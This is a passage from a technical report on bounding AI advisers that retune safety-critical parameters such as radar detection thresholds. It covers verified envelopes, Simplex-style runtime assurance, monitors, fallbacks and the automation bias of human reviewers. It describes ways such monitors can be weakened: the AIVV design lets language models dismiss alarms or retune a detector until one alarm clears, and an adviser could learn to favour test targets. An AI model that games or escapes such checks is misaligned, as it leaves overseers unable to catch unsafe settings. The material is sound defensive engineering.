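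The guarantee covers only the kinds of data that the checker simulates. The drug analyst's error rate exceeded 5% in up to 24 of 690 other scenarios, reaching 5.8%, when volunteers' results affected whether they dropped out. In another experiment, four proposals changed nothing at the sample sizes used in the original tests but raised the error rate at others. The checker detected them because it drew sample sizes at random. A radar guard that always uses the same recordings could miss a harmful change that has no effect on those recordings.

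Scrivens is less optimistic about statistical gates. Suppose a gate judges changes by measured features, and safe and unsafe changes differ by only one standard deviation on average. If the gate may wrongly accept no more than one unsafe change, on average, in a million tests, it can accept at most about 87 of a million safe ones. This limit doesn't apply to a verifier that accepts only what it can prove safe, which Scrivens credits with accepting about 500,000 of a million safe changes. Scrivens's result is compatible with that of Sun and colleagues because they simulate more data as their test gets stricter, whereas Scrivens's gate has a fixed amount of information about each change. A guard with a limited library of recordings is closer to Scrivens's case.

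Proving an envelope in advance avoids the repeated tests. Sun and colleagues show that if an analyst can follow only a fixed set of paths, the analyst's error rate is no higher than that of a rule that returns "yes" whenever any path would. For the radar with 16 cells, any signal that exceeds a permitted threshold also exceeds the lowest one. In uniform noise, Pfa therefore stays at or below 10^-5 whichever multiplier the adviser picks, even if someone replaces the adviser with another model.

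### ADMITBench: gates that cannot offset one another

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the advice that language models give in industrial plants, scores and ranks only proposals that pass all five of its gates. The gates cover the completeness of the record, the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, permission and procedure, and the physical consequences. Requiring a pass on every gate prevents a strong result on one check from hiding a failure on another, which can happen when engineers combine checks into a single score.

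Permission and procedure count for 20% of the final score, but they also act as gates. If they were only averaged in with the other components, a forbidden action that was perfect in every other respect would score 0.80 and beat a permitted action that scored 0.75 on every component.

What the permission gate allows depends on the adviser's authority level. At A0, the adviser may explain, recommend checks and suggest that someone else take over. At A1, it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve, and at A2, it may propose actions within a predefined operating envelope. These levels correspond roughly to the radar advisers that report to an engineer, propose values to an operator, and work inside an envelope. Authority can be reduced during an incident, for example when a sensor becomes unreliable, but the model cannot expand it by describing the situation as urgent.

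ADMITBench also evaluates the diagnosis separately from the action. A radar adviser may correctly attribute false alarms to rain but then recommend a Pfa of 10^-8, which is outside the permitted envelope. Another may wrongly blame interference but recommend leaving the threshold alone until a technician has tested the receiver. Only the second adviser's action is acceptable, but a benchmark that scored only diagnoses would rank the first adviser higher. Holding, verifying and escalating all count as legitimate actions, and one test case requires the adviser to escalate because it lacks the authority to act.

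The first release of ADMITBench covers only two plants, a chemical reactor and a distillation column, and the same project wrote the rules for both. It has no held-out test cases, and Misra and colleagues report no results for any model. They also stress that a pass means only that a proposal satisfied that plant's rules, which people wrote and may have got wrong. ADMITBench is for testing before deployment, so a plant would still need its own guard.

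### AIVV: retuning an alarm threshold within bounds

*AIVV* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets language models retune a fault detector while it runs. The detector monitors the heading of a simulated underwater vehicle. A neural network predicts the next reading, and the detector flags a fault if the prediction error exceeds a bound set by a parameter called the significance level. The level starts at 0.05, which makes the bound high enough to cover about 95% of the errors in normal calibration data. Lowering it to 0.01 raises the coverage to 99% and makes the detector less sensitive.

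When the detector flags a reading, three language models vote on whether the fault is real. If at least two classify the reading as a false alarm, a fourth model proposes a new significance level, more training for the network, or both. A fifth model applies the change to a copy of the detector. If the copy no longer flags the reading, the copy replaces the original.

Any guard should include two features of this design: the models may choose significance levels only between 0.01 and 0.10, and a failed candidate never affects the running detector. The acceptance test is much weaker, because it checks only that an alarm has gone away on a single reading, the one the change was meant to clear. A copy that had stopped detecting real faults would pass. The limits on the significance level don't prevent this, because retraining alters the network itself, and a network that predicts poorly can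 have a wider bound at the same level.

The language models can also dismiss an alarm without changing the detector. If the copy still flags the reading, the three models vote again, and a majority can label the reading normal.

Kwon and colleagues ran three simulated missions 75 times each and counted the runs in which the system handled the fault scenario correctly.

| Version | Hovering | Mapping pattern | Complex mission |
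|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| With the vote | 99% | 80% | 73% |
| With the vote and retuning | 100% | 89% | 93% |

Most of the improvement came from the vote, though retuning added 20 percentage points on the complex mission. On that mission, the detector's accuracy on individual readings also rose from 69% to 85%. Accuracy counts false alarms and missed faults together, so it doesn't show whether retuning made the detector miss more faults.

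The vote depended heavily on which model had which role. When Kwon and colleagues rotated the same five models through the roles, success fell from 100% to between 44% and 56% in three of the four arrangements. Speed is another problem, because a full round of voting and retuning can take about six seconds. The vehicle produces a reading every 20 milliseconds, so about 300 more arrive in that time.

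A stronger acceptance test would replay a fixed library of recorded faults, including slow sensor drift, and reject any copy that missed a fault the original detector caught. It would also compare each copy with the detector that engineers first approved, because the complex mission averaged almost 11 replacements per run.

### What a guard cannot check

A guard can check a proposed value only against the information it has. As He and Yu note, a misconfigured sensor can put a valid signature on a misleading measurement.

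İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, measured how much this matters when a person supplies the false information. The system had to determine from a written requirement which quantity a sensor channel measures and whether its sign is positive or negative. A wrong sign can turn a stabilising control loop into an unstable one. A small language model proposed answers, and a conventional gate released them only if both facts followed from the text. If a fact was missing, the system asked the user once.

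The gate worked well against answers the model made up. On 22 tasks with no valid answer, the model made one up 21 times, and the gate rejected all 21. None of the 83 answers the gate released in the main test was wrong, though one of 146 in later tests was. When İşcan supplied wrong user answers instead, the gate released them in 169 of 431 cases, because it could reject an answer only if the text contradicted it. A technician who tells the radar's guard that a coastal site is open water could cause a similar error.

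The model behind an envelope can also be wrong. The baseline radar's formulas use an exponential noise model. Weinberg reports that this model suited the low-resolution radars of the 1960s but does not suit sea clutter seen by modern high-resolution radar, for which classical detectors can fail to hold Pfa constant. A guard that uses these formulas at sea could approve a multiplier that produces far more false alarms than the guard calculates.

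The guard also cannot check whether the requirement is strict enough. The envelope from 16.9 to 23.1 guarantees a Pd of 0.5 at 15 dB, but for a smaller aircraft at 10 dB it allows a Pd of only 0.14 to 0.23. If detecting such aircraft matters, engineers have to add them to the requirement.

Finally, an adviser may fail to propose a change that the radar needs, which leaves the guard with nothing to check. Only a monitor on the running system can detect that conditions no longer match the envelope's assumptions.

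### The objection that little remains for AI

If engineers can define every safe setting in advance, they may not need AI to choose among them. İşcan's results support this objection. When İşcan repeated the main test without the language model, the system released the same 83 answers. The model's 183 calls had only reduced the number of questions the system asked the user. It asked none on four tasks, and on 11 others it asked for one fact instead of two.

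The objection is largely right for the baseline radar, because an engineer can compare all eight combinations in its envelope in an afternoon. He and Yu accept the same point for small, well-structured problems, where they found conventional software faster, cheaper and more reliable than a language model.

AI appears more useful where finding an answer is much harder than checking it. In one test, a proposal had to follow from a chain of rules hidden among at least 80 irrelevant ones. A conventional search reached its limit without approving any of the eight valid proposals. When an outside proposer supplied the chain, the guard could verify it in less than a third of a millisecond. Language models can also read maintenance notes and incident reports, which conventional rules cannot easily use, and suggest what to test next.

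AI can also help before deployment by finding the edges of the envelope. Wang and colleagues estimate that one drone program's three controller settings allow about six million combinations. Simulating each one for even 100 seconds would take 19 years. In 2021, Han and colleagues used a trained network to predict which settings were worth simulating. Wang and colleagues later searched for the boundary without machine learning, so here too there is a good conventional alternative to AI. AI's mistakes are easier to contain at this stage because engineers can check the results before any setting reaches a drone in flight.

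## Monitoring the running system and falling back

A guard checks a value before it takes effect, but the radar may then run with that value for months, during which the clutter can change or the receiver can develop a fault. A monitor therefore checks the running system for signs that it is becoming unsafe. If there are any, the system returns to a fallback, which is a verified parameter set or simpler mode. Engineers call this combination of monitor and fallback runtime assurance.

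### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance began as a way to upgrade software without stopping the equipment. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never adopted a proven improvement because the last attempt to change its control code had halted production. Critical systems usually ran copies of one program on several computers and used the majority's output. That protects against a broken computer but makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote them, and if they upgrade the majority, any error caused by a bug in the new version becomes the system's output.

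Their alternative, called Simplex, was first meant for upgrading feedback controllers and radars while they ran. It keeps a simple, trusted program alongside the new one. The two programs may produce different outputs, as long as both meet the safety requirements. A monitor watches the equipment, and a switch hands control to the trusted program if the new one is about to cause harm. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the idea to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

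Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting method but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast method rearrange the list but prevent it from adding or altering items, then check that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow method sorts the list, so the result is always correct, however badly the fast method performs.

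A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list because the correct command may be unknown. Simplex therefore allows any command that leaves the equipment in a state from which the trusted program can still recover. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its main flight-control software should stay within the range that a simpler second controller, based on the 747's, can handle.

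### When the fallback must take over

Sha and colleagues divide a system's states into three classes. In operational states the system works normally, mishap states involve damage or injury, and hazardous states lie between the two. A monitor that reacts only after a mishap is too late to prevent it, and one that reacts only when the system is deep in a hazardous state may also be too late.

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. The untrusted component may stay in control only while every state the system could reach before the fallback takes over is in that set. The delay before the fallback takes over is the sum of the time between checks, the time needed to detect a problem and the time needed to switch.

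Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, work this out for drones. In one example, two drones fly towards each other, each at a speed of up to V, and must stay at least D apart. The fallback moves one drone sideways with acceleration A, which takes √(2D/A) seconds to cover the distance D. If the monitor checks every τ seconds, the untrusted controller may continue only while the gap is greater than

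D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

With a required distance of 100 metres, a top speed of 20 metres per second and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the drone must start its manoeuvre at 540 metres if the monitor checks every second, and at 700 metres if it checks every five seconds. A monitor that checks less often has to intervene earlier, which leaves the untrusted controller less room.

Slagel and colleagues used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to establish a general rule for such designs. An engineer has to prove three things:

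1. The system starts in a safe state, with either the switching condition or the fallback's starting condition met.
2. While the untrusted component is in control, the system stays safe, and whenever the switching condition fails, the fallback's starting condition holds.
3. From that starting condition, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The second proof treats the untrusted component as a black box with known limits, such as a top speed, so the engineer does not have to analyse a neural network.

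### What the aviation guidance requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (F3269-21, 2021) turns this idea into a set of components. The working group at ASTM, a standards organisation, had mainly drones in mind.

| Component in F3269-21 | What it does | Equivalent in the baseline radar |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the main job without having passed conventional checks | The adviser |
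| Input manager | Validates incoming data before the other trusted components use them | A check on noise readings and test results |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and chooses which output to use | A count of detected test targets |
| Switch | Passes on the chosen output | Software that loads a parameter set between turns |
| Recovery function | Keeps the larger system in a safe state | The fallback |

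ASTM distinguishes the limits that the system must never exceed from the threshold at which the monitor acts. If the system exceeds a limit, the runtime assurance has failed, whatever the AI did, so the monitor has to act before the system reaches that limit. The 2017 edition listed the delays to allow for: processing the sensor data, reaching a decision, starting the recovery and completing it.

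The monitor and the fallback must also cover the same operating points. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues from the working group, says that each operating point must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can deal with it. Where either is missing, designers must add it or prohibit the complex function from operating there. If the radar's monitor could not test detection over the sea, for example, the adviser would have to leave the settings for that sector alone.

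NASA's guidance, *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), divides the work in much the same way. It adds that conditions that disable the main system must not also disable the monitor or the fallback. In one example already in service, a military aircraft's automatic ground-collision avoidance system warns the pilot and takes control only if the pilot does not respond.

The two documents differ on how much checking the untrusted complex function still needs. ASTM offers runtime assurance as an alternative to conventional checks on that function, although it advises against using runtime assurance to compensate for poor design. Brat and Pai keep all the requirements on the function, because it could interact with the monitor in unexpected and dangerous ways. The stricter position is sensible for the radar, because poor advice would trigger the fallback often, and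 each time the radar might already have missed some aircraft.

### Fallbacks that nobody has verified

A trusted fallback can be as hard to build as the main system. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the fallback in advance. At each step, the main controller proposes a command, and the fallback controller computes a plan that starts with that command and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as aircraft flying away from one another. A trusted decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the module continues with the last stored plan.

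Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, if it starts with a safe plan and the module never accepts an unsafe one. They also prove that a good main controller keeps control throughout if the other components work perfectly. In a simulation of three F-16s crossing a circle, an unverified neural-network controller let two aircraft come within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With 15 aircraft, the minimum separation under Black-Box Simplex was 1,500.5 feet.

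This method depends on fast computation and an accurate model of how the system moves. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one laptop simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each aircraft in the two seconds between decisions. The aircraft would still be safe because the module would use its stored plan, but the module would often take over from the main controller.

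The method suits a radar adviser less well, since engineers cannot predict which aircraft will appear or how the clutter will change. But the radar should still follow the method's rule of never applying a new setting without storing a checked way to revert it.

### Letting the monitor use the AI's output

A cautious monitor can make a system safe but nearly useless. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in self-driving cars. It builds on an earlier design in which a conventional detector uses laser measurements to find obstacles that the AI has missed. The detector is certain to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The distance at which detection is certain sets the maximum speed from which the car can always stop in time. But the detector has no lane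 information, so it may stop the car for an object beside the road.

Synergistic Simplex lets information pass in both directions between the AI and the safety layer. If the AI proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the constraint it broke and requests another proposal. If the second proposal also fails, the fallback takes over. Theorem 1 shows that this is safe as long as the check never approves an unsafe action and a safe fallback always exists. The radar's guard could similarly send the adviser the multiplier's upper limit of 23.1. Allowing another attempt is riskier if the guard relies on a statistical test, because each attempt adds another chance of wrongly accepting an unsafe proposal.

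Passing information from the AI to the safety layer is more controversial, because safety standards normally rule it out. Under Theorem 2, the safety layer can use an AI output if that output neither feeds into the obstacle detector nor depends on it. Bansal and colleagues use the AI's estimate of the lane boundaries, and show that if a missed obstacle is the only fault, it still cannot cause a collision.

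Theorem 3 deals with what happens if both the lane estimate and the AI's obstacle detection are wrong. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault misleads the car's planner, f₂ the probability that the obstacle fault does, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault also misleads the safety layer. The risk is then

- f₁ with the earlier design,
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with Synergistic Simplex, and
- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) with the AI alone.

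If all three probabilities are 50%, the risks are 50%, 62.5% and 75%. The extra information therefore adds to the driver's risk, but only when both functions fail together.

Under Theorem 4, the safety layer must not use any output that the AI's obstacle detector depends on, because one fault could then make both fail. A radar designer could easily break this rule. Suppose the adviser maps the rain and uses the map to choose thresholds, while the monitor uses the same map to discount missed targets in rain. An error in the map would then cause a bad threshold and also hide its effect.

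The tests ran each design ten times in each simulated scenario. When an undetected obstacle was in the car's lane, the AI alone crashed every time, while both designs with a safety layer stopped every time. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, no design crashed, but the earlier design completed the route in 10% of runs and Synergistic Simplex in 70%. In a separate simulator, where the AI could respond to constraints, it found a way past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. No test combined both directions of communication.

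The guarantee assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and a correct lane estimate. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because one neural network produced both the lane estimate and the obstacle detections from the same camera and laser data. Input that the network handles badly could easily make both wrong. The experiments would not have revealed this, because Bansal and colleagues simulated missed obstacles by replaying the driving commands from an empty road, which did not affect the lane estimate.

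### When the untrusted output is a parameter

A drone's monitor can measure the distance to another drone regardless of what the controller does. Monitoring a radar is harder because the parameter being checked also affects the data the monitor uses. If the adviser raises the detection threshold too far, the radar will miss aircraft, and its own detections will contain no record of them.

The monitor therefore needs a signal that does not depend on the threshold. The most controllable one is an injected test target, an artificial echo of known strength that the monitor adds to the received signal at a known place. The monitor counts how many of these targets the detector finds, then removes them before they reach the tracker. Replies from aircraft transponders can also reveal missed aircraft, but the radar has no control over where those aircraft are or how strong their echoes are.

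Suppose the adviser again cuts Pfa from 10^-6 to 10^-8, which lowers Pd at 20 dB from 0.81 to 0.71. How many test targets does the monitor need to notice? If it may raise a false alarm in 5% of tests and must detect the loss in 90%, the standard formula is

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the old and new values of Pd. The unrounded values are 0.806 and 0.713, which gives about 174 targets. (The rounded values give the 150 looks mentioned earlier.) The monitor calls for the fallback if the detector finds 131 or fewer. At one target per turn, on an antenna that turns every four seconds, a little faster than the one assumed earlier, the test takes nearly 12 minutes.

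A wait of 174 turns is far too long for the switching condition. In that time, two airliners approaching each other head-on at 250 metres per second each would together cover about 350 kilometres. An aircraft at 20 dB would also have about three runs of three successive misses, compared with one at the old setting. Restoring the threshold takes one turn but does not undo those misses.

The guard needs no test targets to reject the new multiplier before it affects any turn, because the value, 34.6, is above the envelope's upper limit of 23.1. Engineers should rely on the check before acceptance whenever they can calculate a value's effect, and keep the monitor for what the calculation leaves out.

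Engineers can also make the monitor faster by using weaker targets, which the change affects more. At 15 dB, Pd falls from 0.52 to 0.36, and 82 targets are enough. With ten targets per turn, the test takes nine turns, or 36 seconds. However, if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a monitor that repeats it all day would needlessly call for the fallback about 120 times a day. Reducing that chance to one in 100,000 takes about 300 targets, or two minutes, and leaves one false alarm every four or five months.

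How quickly the monitor detects a loss depends even more on the size of the loss than on the number of targets per turn. It can detect a fall in Pd from 0.81 to 0.34 after about eight targets at 20 dB. At 15 dB, the envelope requires a Pd of at least 0.5 and the baseline setting achieves 0.52. Telling those two values apart takes about 7,000 targets, so the monitor can catch large failures quickly, but only the guard can enforce the exact limit.

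Where the test signal enters matters as much as how many targets it contains. The water in the antenna cabling described earlier weakens every echo by 5 dB. Targets that the monitor adds digitally, after the receiver, bypass the cable and look normal. If the monitor instead injects them at the antenna end of the cable, Pd falls from 0.81 to 0.52, and about 20 targets are enough to reveal the fault. The targets should cover shorelines and other difficult places as well as clear sky.

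Each test target raises the noise estimate for the 16 cells that count it as a neighbour and can mask a real aircraft there. Ten targets affect about 160 of the radar's million cells per turn, so the monitor can easily place them away from existing tracks. The data sent to the adviser should exclude the test targets, because an adviser that learns from detections could otherwise come to favour settings that suit them instead of real aircraft.

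### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Another kind of monitor checks the adviser's input instead of the radar's performance. It raises an alarm if current data differ too much from the adviser's training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. For example, if an adviser was trained in a temperate climate, the monitor could attach a warning to its advice during its first sandstorm.

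Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) reviewed these methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* and found that some researchers treat unfamiliar input as dangerous. A system may handle an unfamiliar situation safely, and it may fail in a familiar one because its training data had gaps or it learned the wrong patterns from that data. Even in ordinary weather, an adviser could make the proposal to cut Pfa to 10^-8.

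They also warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. Suppose conditions are unfamiliar on one turn in a thousand, and the detector is right 99% of the time in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. In a day of 21,600 turns, it would correctly flag about 21 and wrongly flag about 216, so more than nine in ten warnings would be false. Slightly unfamiliar input is the hardest to recognise, even though a small difference can matter. For example, a detector that measures average noise may not distinguish a shoreline from open water with light rain.

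These detectors are still useful for deciding when to withdraw the adviser's authority. If the input looks unfamiliar, the guard can refuse new proposals while the radar keeps using settings that test targets show are working. The worst result of a false warning is then a missed improvement. Using the same warning to trigger the fallback would cause hundreds of needless changes a day.

### Switching back and forth

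A system that returns control to the untrusted component as soon as conditions look normal may switch back and forth repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. Nagarajan and colleagues advise designers to prevent chattering, and Brat and Pai recommend ensuring that switching does not itself make the system unstable. Designers usually prevent chattering by leaving a gap between the conditions for entering and leaving the fallback, often with a minimum time between the two.

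In Slagel and colleagues' example of two drones, the untrusted controller regains control only once the other drone has passed and is more than the required distance behind, so the state of the system shows that the danger is over. A radar gives no such evidence, because finding test targets at the expected rate under the fallback shows only that the fallback works. If the monitor took two minutes to detect a bad setting, tested the fallback for two minutes and then let the adviser apply the same setting again, and this cycle kept repeating, the bad setting would be in force about half the time.

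The adviser's setting should therefore stay out of use until it has passed a new trial. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard suggested that repeated recoveries during one mission may mean the complex function is not working properly. A simple rule for the radar would be to suspend the adviser's authority after two fallbacks in a day, until an engineer has investigated.

Each switch can also disturb the detector. If the fallback averages the noise over the previous 20 looks and starts with an empty memory, it needs 20 looks for a reliable estimate. The fallback should therefore keep updating that average even when it is not in control.

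### Choosing a fallback

A surveillance radar has no safe response equivalent to a car braking or a fixed-wing drone circling, because aircraft keep flying whether or not it detects them. Lowering the detection threshold gives controllers too many false alarms, and raising it makes the radar miss aircraft, so neither change is cautious in every situation.

Freezing the parameters is right if the adviser fails while the current settings still suit the conditions. But if the settings are the problem, as when a threshold raised for a rainstorm is still in place after the rain stops, freezing them prolongs the harm. Returning to the baseline settings is not safe everywhere either, since they cause far too many false alarms at the shoreline described earlier.

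| Fallback | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the current settings | The adviser has stopped, but detection is still good | The current settings are causing the problem |
| Restore the previous set | The latest change caused the problem | Conditions have changed since the previous set was in use |
| Load a verified set for the site | Engineers have tested the set in the present conditions | The receiver has changed or the conditions are new |
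| Use a simpler detector | Its behaviour is easier to predict | Too many weak aircraft go undetected |
| Declare the sector unreliable | No setting meets the requirement | Controllers have no other way to separate aircraft |

Where it can, the monitor should choose among these according to the cause of the problem. If test targets start disappearing just after a parameter change, restoring the previous set is the obvious first step. If they still disappear afterwards, the receiver may have a fault, such as a failed amplifier, that another parameter change will not repair. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex can fail after a physical fault, because engineers designed the fallback for the system as it was before the fault.

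Sometimes no parameter set is good enough. If jamming raises the noise tenfold, an aircraft that normally appears at 20 dB appears at 10 dB. With the baseline settings, Pd is then about 0.15, and the chance of three successive misses is about 61%. Even the lowest multiplier in the envelope raises Pd only to 0.23. The radar should then alert controllers that the sector is unreliable, so that they can use transponders or another radar, or keep aircraft further apart. Because this fallback relies on the controllers, designers have to agree the procedure with them in advance.

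### The burden of proof

Critics can object that runtime assurance only shifts the burden of proving safety from the AI system to the monitor and the fallback. Brat and Pai accept much of this. They say that runtime assurance must itself be trusted, must not create new hazards, and needs at least as much assurance as the system it watches. Nagarajan and colleagues likewise require the trusted components to meet the assurance level that the complex function would have needed.

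The exchange is worthwhile if those components are much simpler. In Sha's sorting example, checking that a list is in order is far easier than verifying a fast sorting program. The baseline radar's components are also simple. Its fallback is a conventional detector whose performance can be calculated from formulas, and its monitor mostly does counting.

The objection is stronger where no simple trusted component can do the job. Bansal and colleagues' safety layer can guarantee a stop only for stationary obstacles that are tall enough, so the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road. Black-Box Simplex works without a proven fallback controller but needs a correct decision module and an accurate model of the system. In both cases, the AI can act in ways that nobody has shown the safety layer can catch.

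Even when a design has been proved correct, errors can enter between the mathematics and the product. In another of Slagel and colleagues' examples, one drone follows another and must brake if it gets too close. The printed switching condition requires a smaller gap when the monitor checks less often, but it should require a larger one, because the follower travels further between checks. With a speed difference of up to 20 metres per second, braking at 2 metres per second squared and checks five seconds apart, the formula gives a margin of 75 metres above the minimum distance, but the follower needs 200. This is probably a misprint, but an engineer who copied the formula would build an unsafe monitor.

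Engineers should test the finished monitor as well as prove its design. On a test radar, they can load the setting with a Pfa of 10^-8, weaken the echoes by 5 dB or stop the supply of test targets, then measure how long the radar takes to reach a working fallback. Losing the test targets has to count as a failure, because otherwise a monitor with no evidence could report that nothing is wrong.

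## Having people review the advice

The guard and the monitor can use only the data that engineers have connected to them. A person may also know that a new building blocks part of the radar's view, or that a technician is about to replace the receiver. Requiring that person's approval adds protection only if they reject unsafe proposals that the guard would let through, rather than approving almost anything. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI systems in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other, because workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it.

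Accepting an AI system's proposal should take as much effort as rejecting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. A radar operator who can accept a proposal with one click but must write a justification to reject it has the same incentive to let errors through.

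### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over evidence that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. People either act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. A radar engineer might approve a higher threshold even though transponder replies show that the radar is already missing aircraft. The engineer might also leave an outdated setting in place because the AI has not suggested changing it.

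*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

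Doctors did much better in a more realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a nurse played by a researcher. They chose doses of two drugs, saw an AI recommendation, and said whether they would stop it if it were about to take effect automatically. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a second opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones.

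These conditions made the reviewers' task easier. They had committed to a dose beforehand and were under no time pressure, and the unsafe doses were extreme. A radar's guard would already have rejected values that extreme, leaving a human reviewer to catch values that are inside the approved envelope but wrong for the current situation.

A study of subtler errors is therefore more relevant, though it included only six breast radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, Filippo Pesapane's team had them read 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36% of cases when they saw it before judging the mammogram themselves. The rate was 42% for the least experienced pair and 30% for the most experienced. The researchers caution against treating these figures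 as real-world rates, because a deployed AI would make far fewer errors.

Experts can also overlook a problem because the adviser didn't flag it. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the British breast-screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. When the AI wrongly marked healthy cases, readers cleared more of them than they had without it. A radar reviewer may also be better at spotting a bad proposal than at noticing a missing one, so someone should check the settings on a fixed schedule, whether or not the adviser has proposed a change.

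Researchers disagree about how strong the bias is among experts at work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four negative studies used experts doing familiar work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticises controlled studies for mostly using artificial checking tasks. But the screening readers showed the bias even though they were experts doing something close to their normal job, so experience does not reliably protect against it.

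Training in AI is not enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases after taking a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Those who received error-free advice scored 85% on average, and those who received wrong advice in three of the cases scored 73%. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

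People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at the US Military Academy. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so less often. A reviewer who rejects a good proposal can leave a radar running with a setting that no longer suits the conditions.

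### Who may approve which change

Changes that reach further or last longer should need approval from someone more senior. One workable division for the baseline radar is as follows.

| Change | Approver |
|---|---|
| Temporary change in one sector, inside the envelope | Operator on duty, with an engineer on call |
| Lasting change, or one that affects the whole radar, inside the envelope | Radar engineer |
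| New or wider envelope | Radar engineer and a safety reviewer from another team |
| Suppression of any warning | The same two people, with an expiry date |

Festor and colleagues' results support letting less experienced staff approve minor changes if they can ask for help. Physicians with under five years in intensive care asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for their seniors. As a result, they stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations, compared with 91% for the seniors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But juniors may be easier to pressure. When the nurse argued for an unsafe recommendation, only two physicians gave in, and both were junior.

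A second approver helps most if the two approvers judge the advice separately. If each misses a third of subtle errors, and they miss them independently, together they miss a ninth. A second approver who sees the first signature before looking at the evidence will probably add much less.

### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

The reviewer should reach a judgement before seeing the advice. For the radar, that means looking at the noise readings, false-alarm counts and test-target results, then recording whether to change the settings and in which direction. Yan (2026) tested this order on trainee teachers in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. When the AI's advice was wrong, those who had judged first chose correctly 53.5%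 of the time, against 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was right, the two groups scored about the same, 65% and 66%.

The same precaution did little to help Pesapane's radiologists. After recording their own rating, they still switched to the wrong rating in 34% of cases. This may be because Yan's misleading advice conflicted with facts in the scenario, whereas a rating that is off by one category is harder to spot as an error. Judging first is still worthwhile because the recorded judgments let engineers count how often reviewers abandon a correct view.

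That record should include the intended action as well as the diagnosis. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists who had classified a mammogram correctly changed the patient's treatment plan to match a wrong AI estimate in 19% of such cases. Similarly, a radar engineer could correctly identify rain as the cause of false alarms and then approve a lasting threshold increase when one is needed for only an hour.

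The software then shows the proposal. Suppose the adviser wants to widen the window at a coastal site.

| What the reviewer sees | Example |
|---|---|
| Current and proposed values | Window of 16 cells, to become 32; Pfa stays at 10^-6 |
| Effect on missed aircraft | Pd at 15 dB rises from 0.52 to 0.59; the chance of three successive misses falls from 11% to 7% |
| Effect on false alarms | None over open water; about twice as many along the shore |
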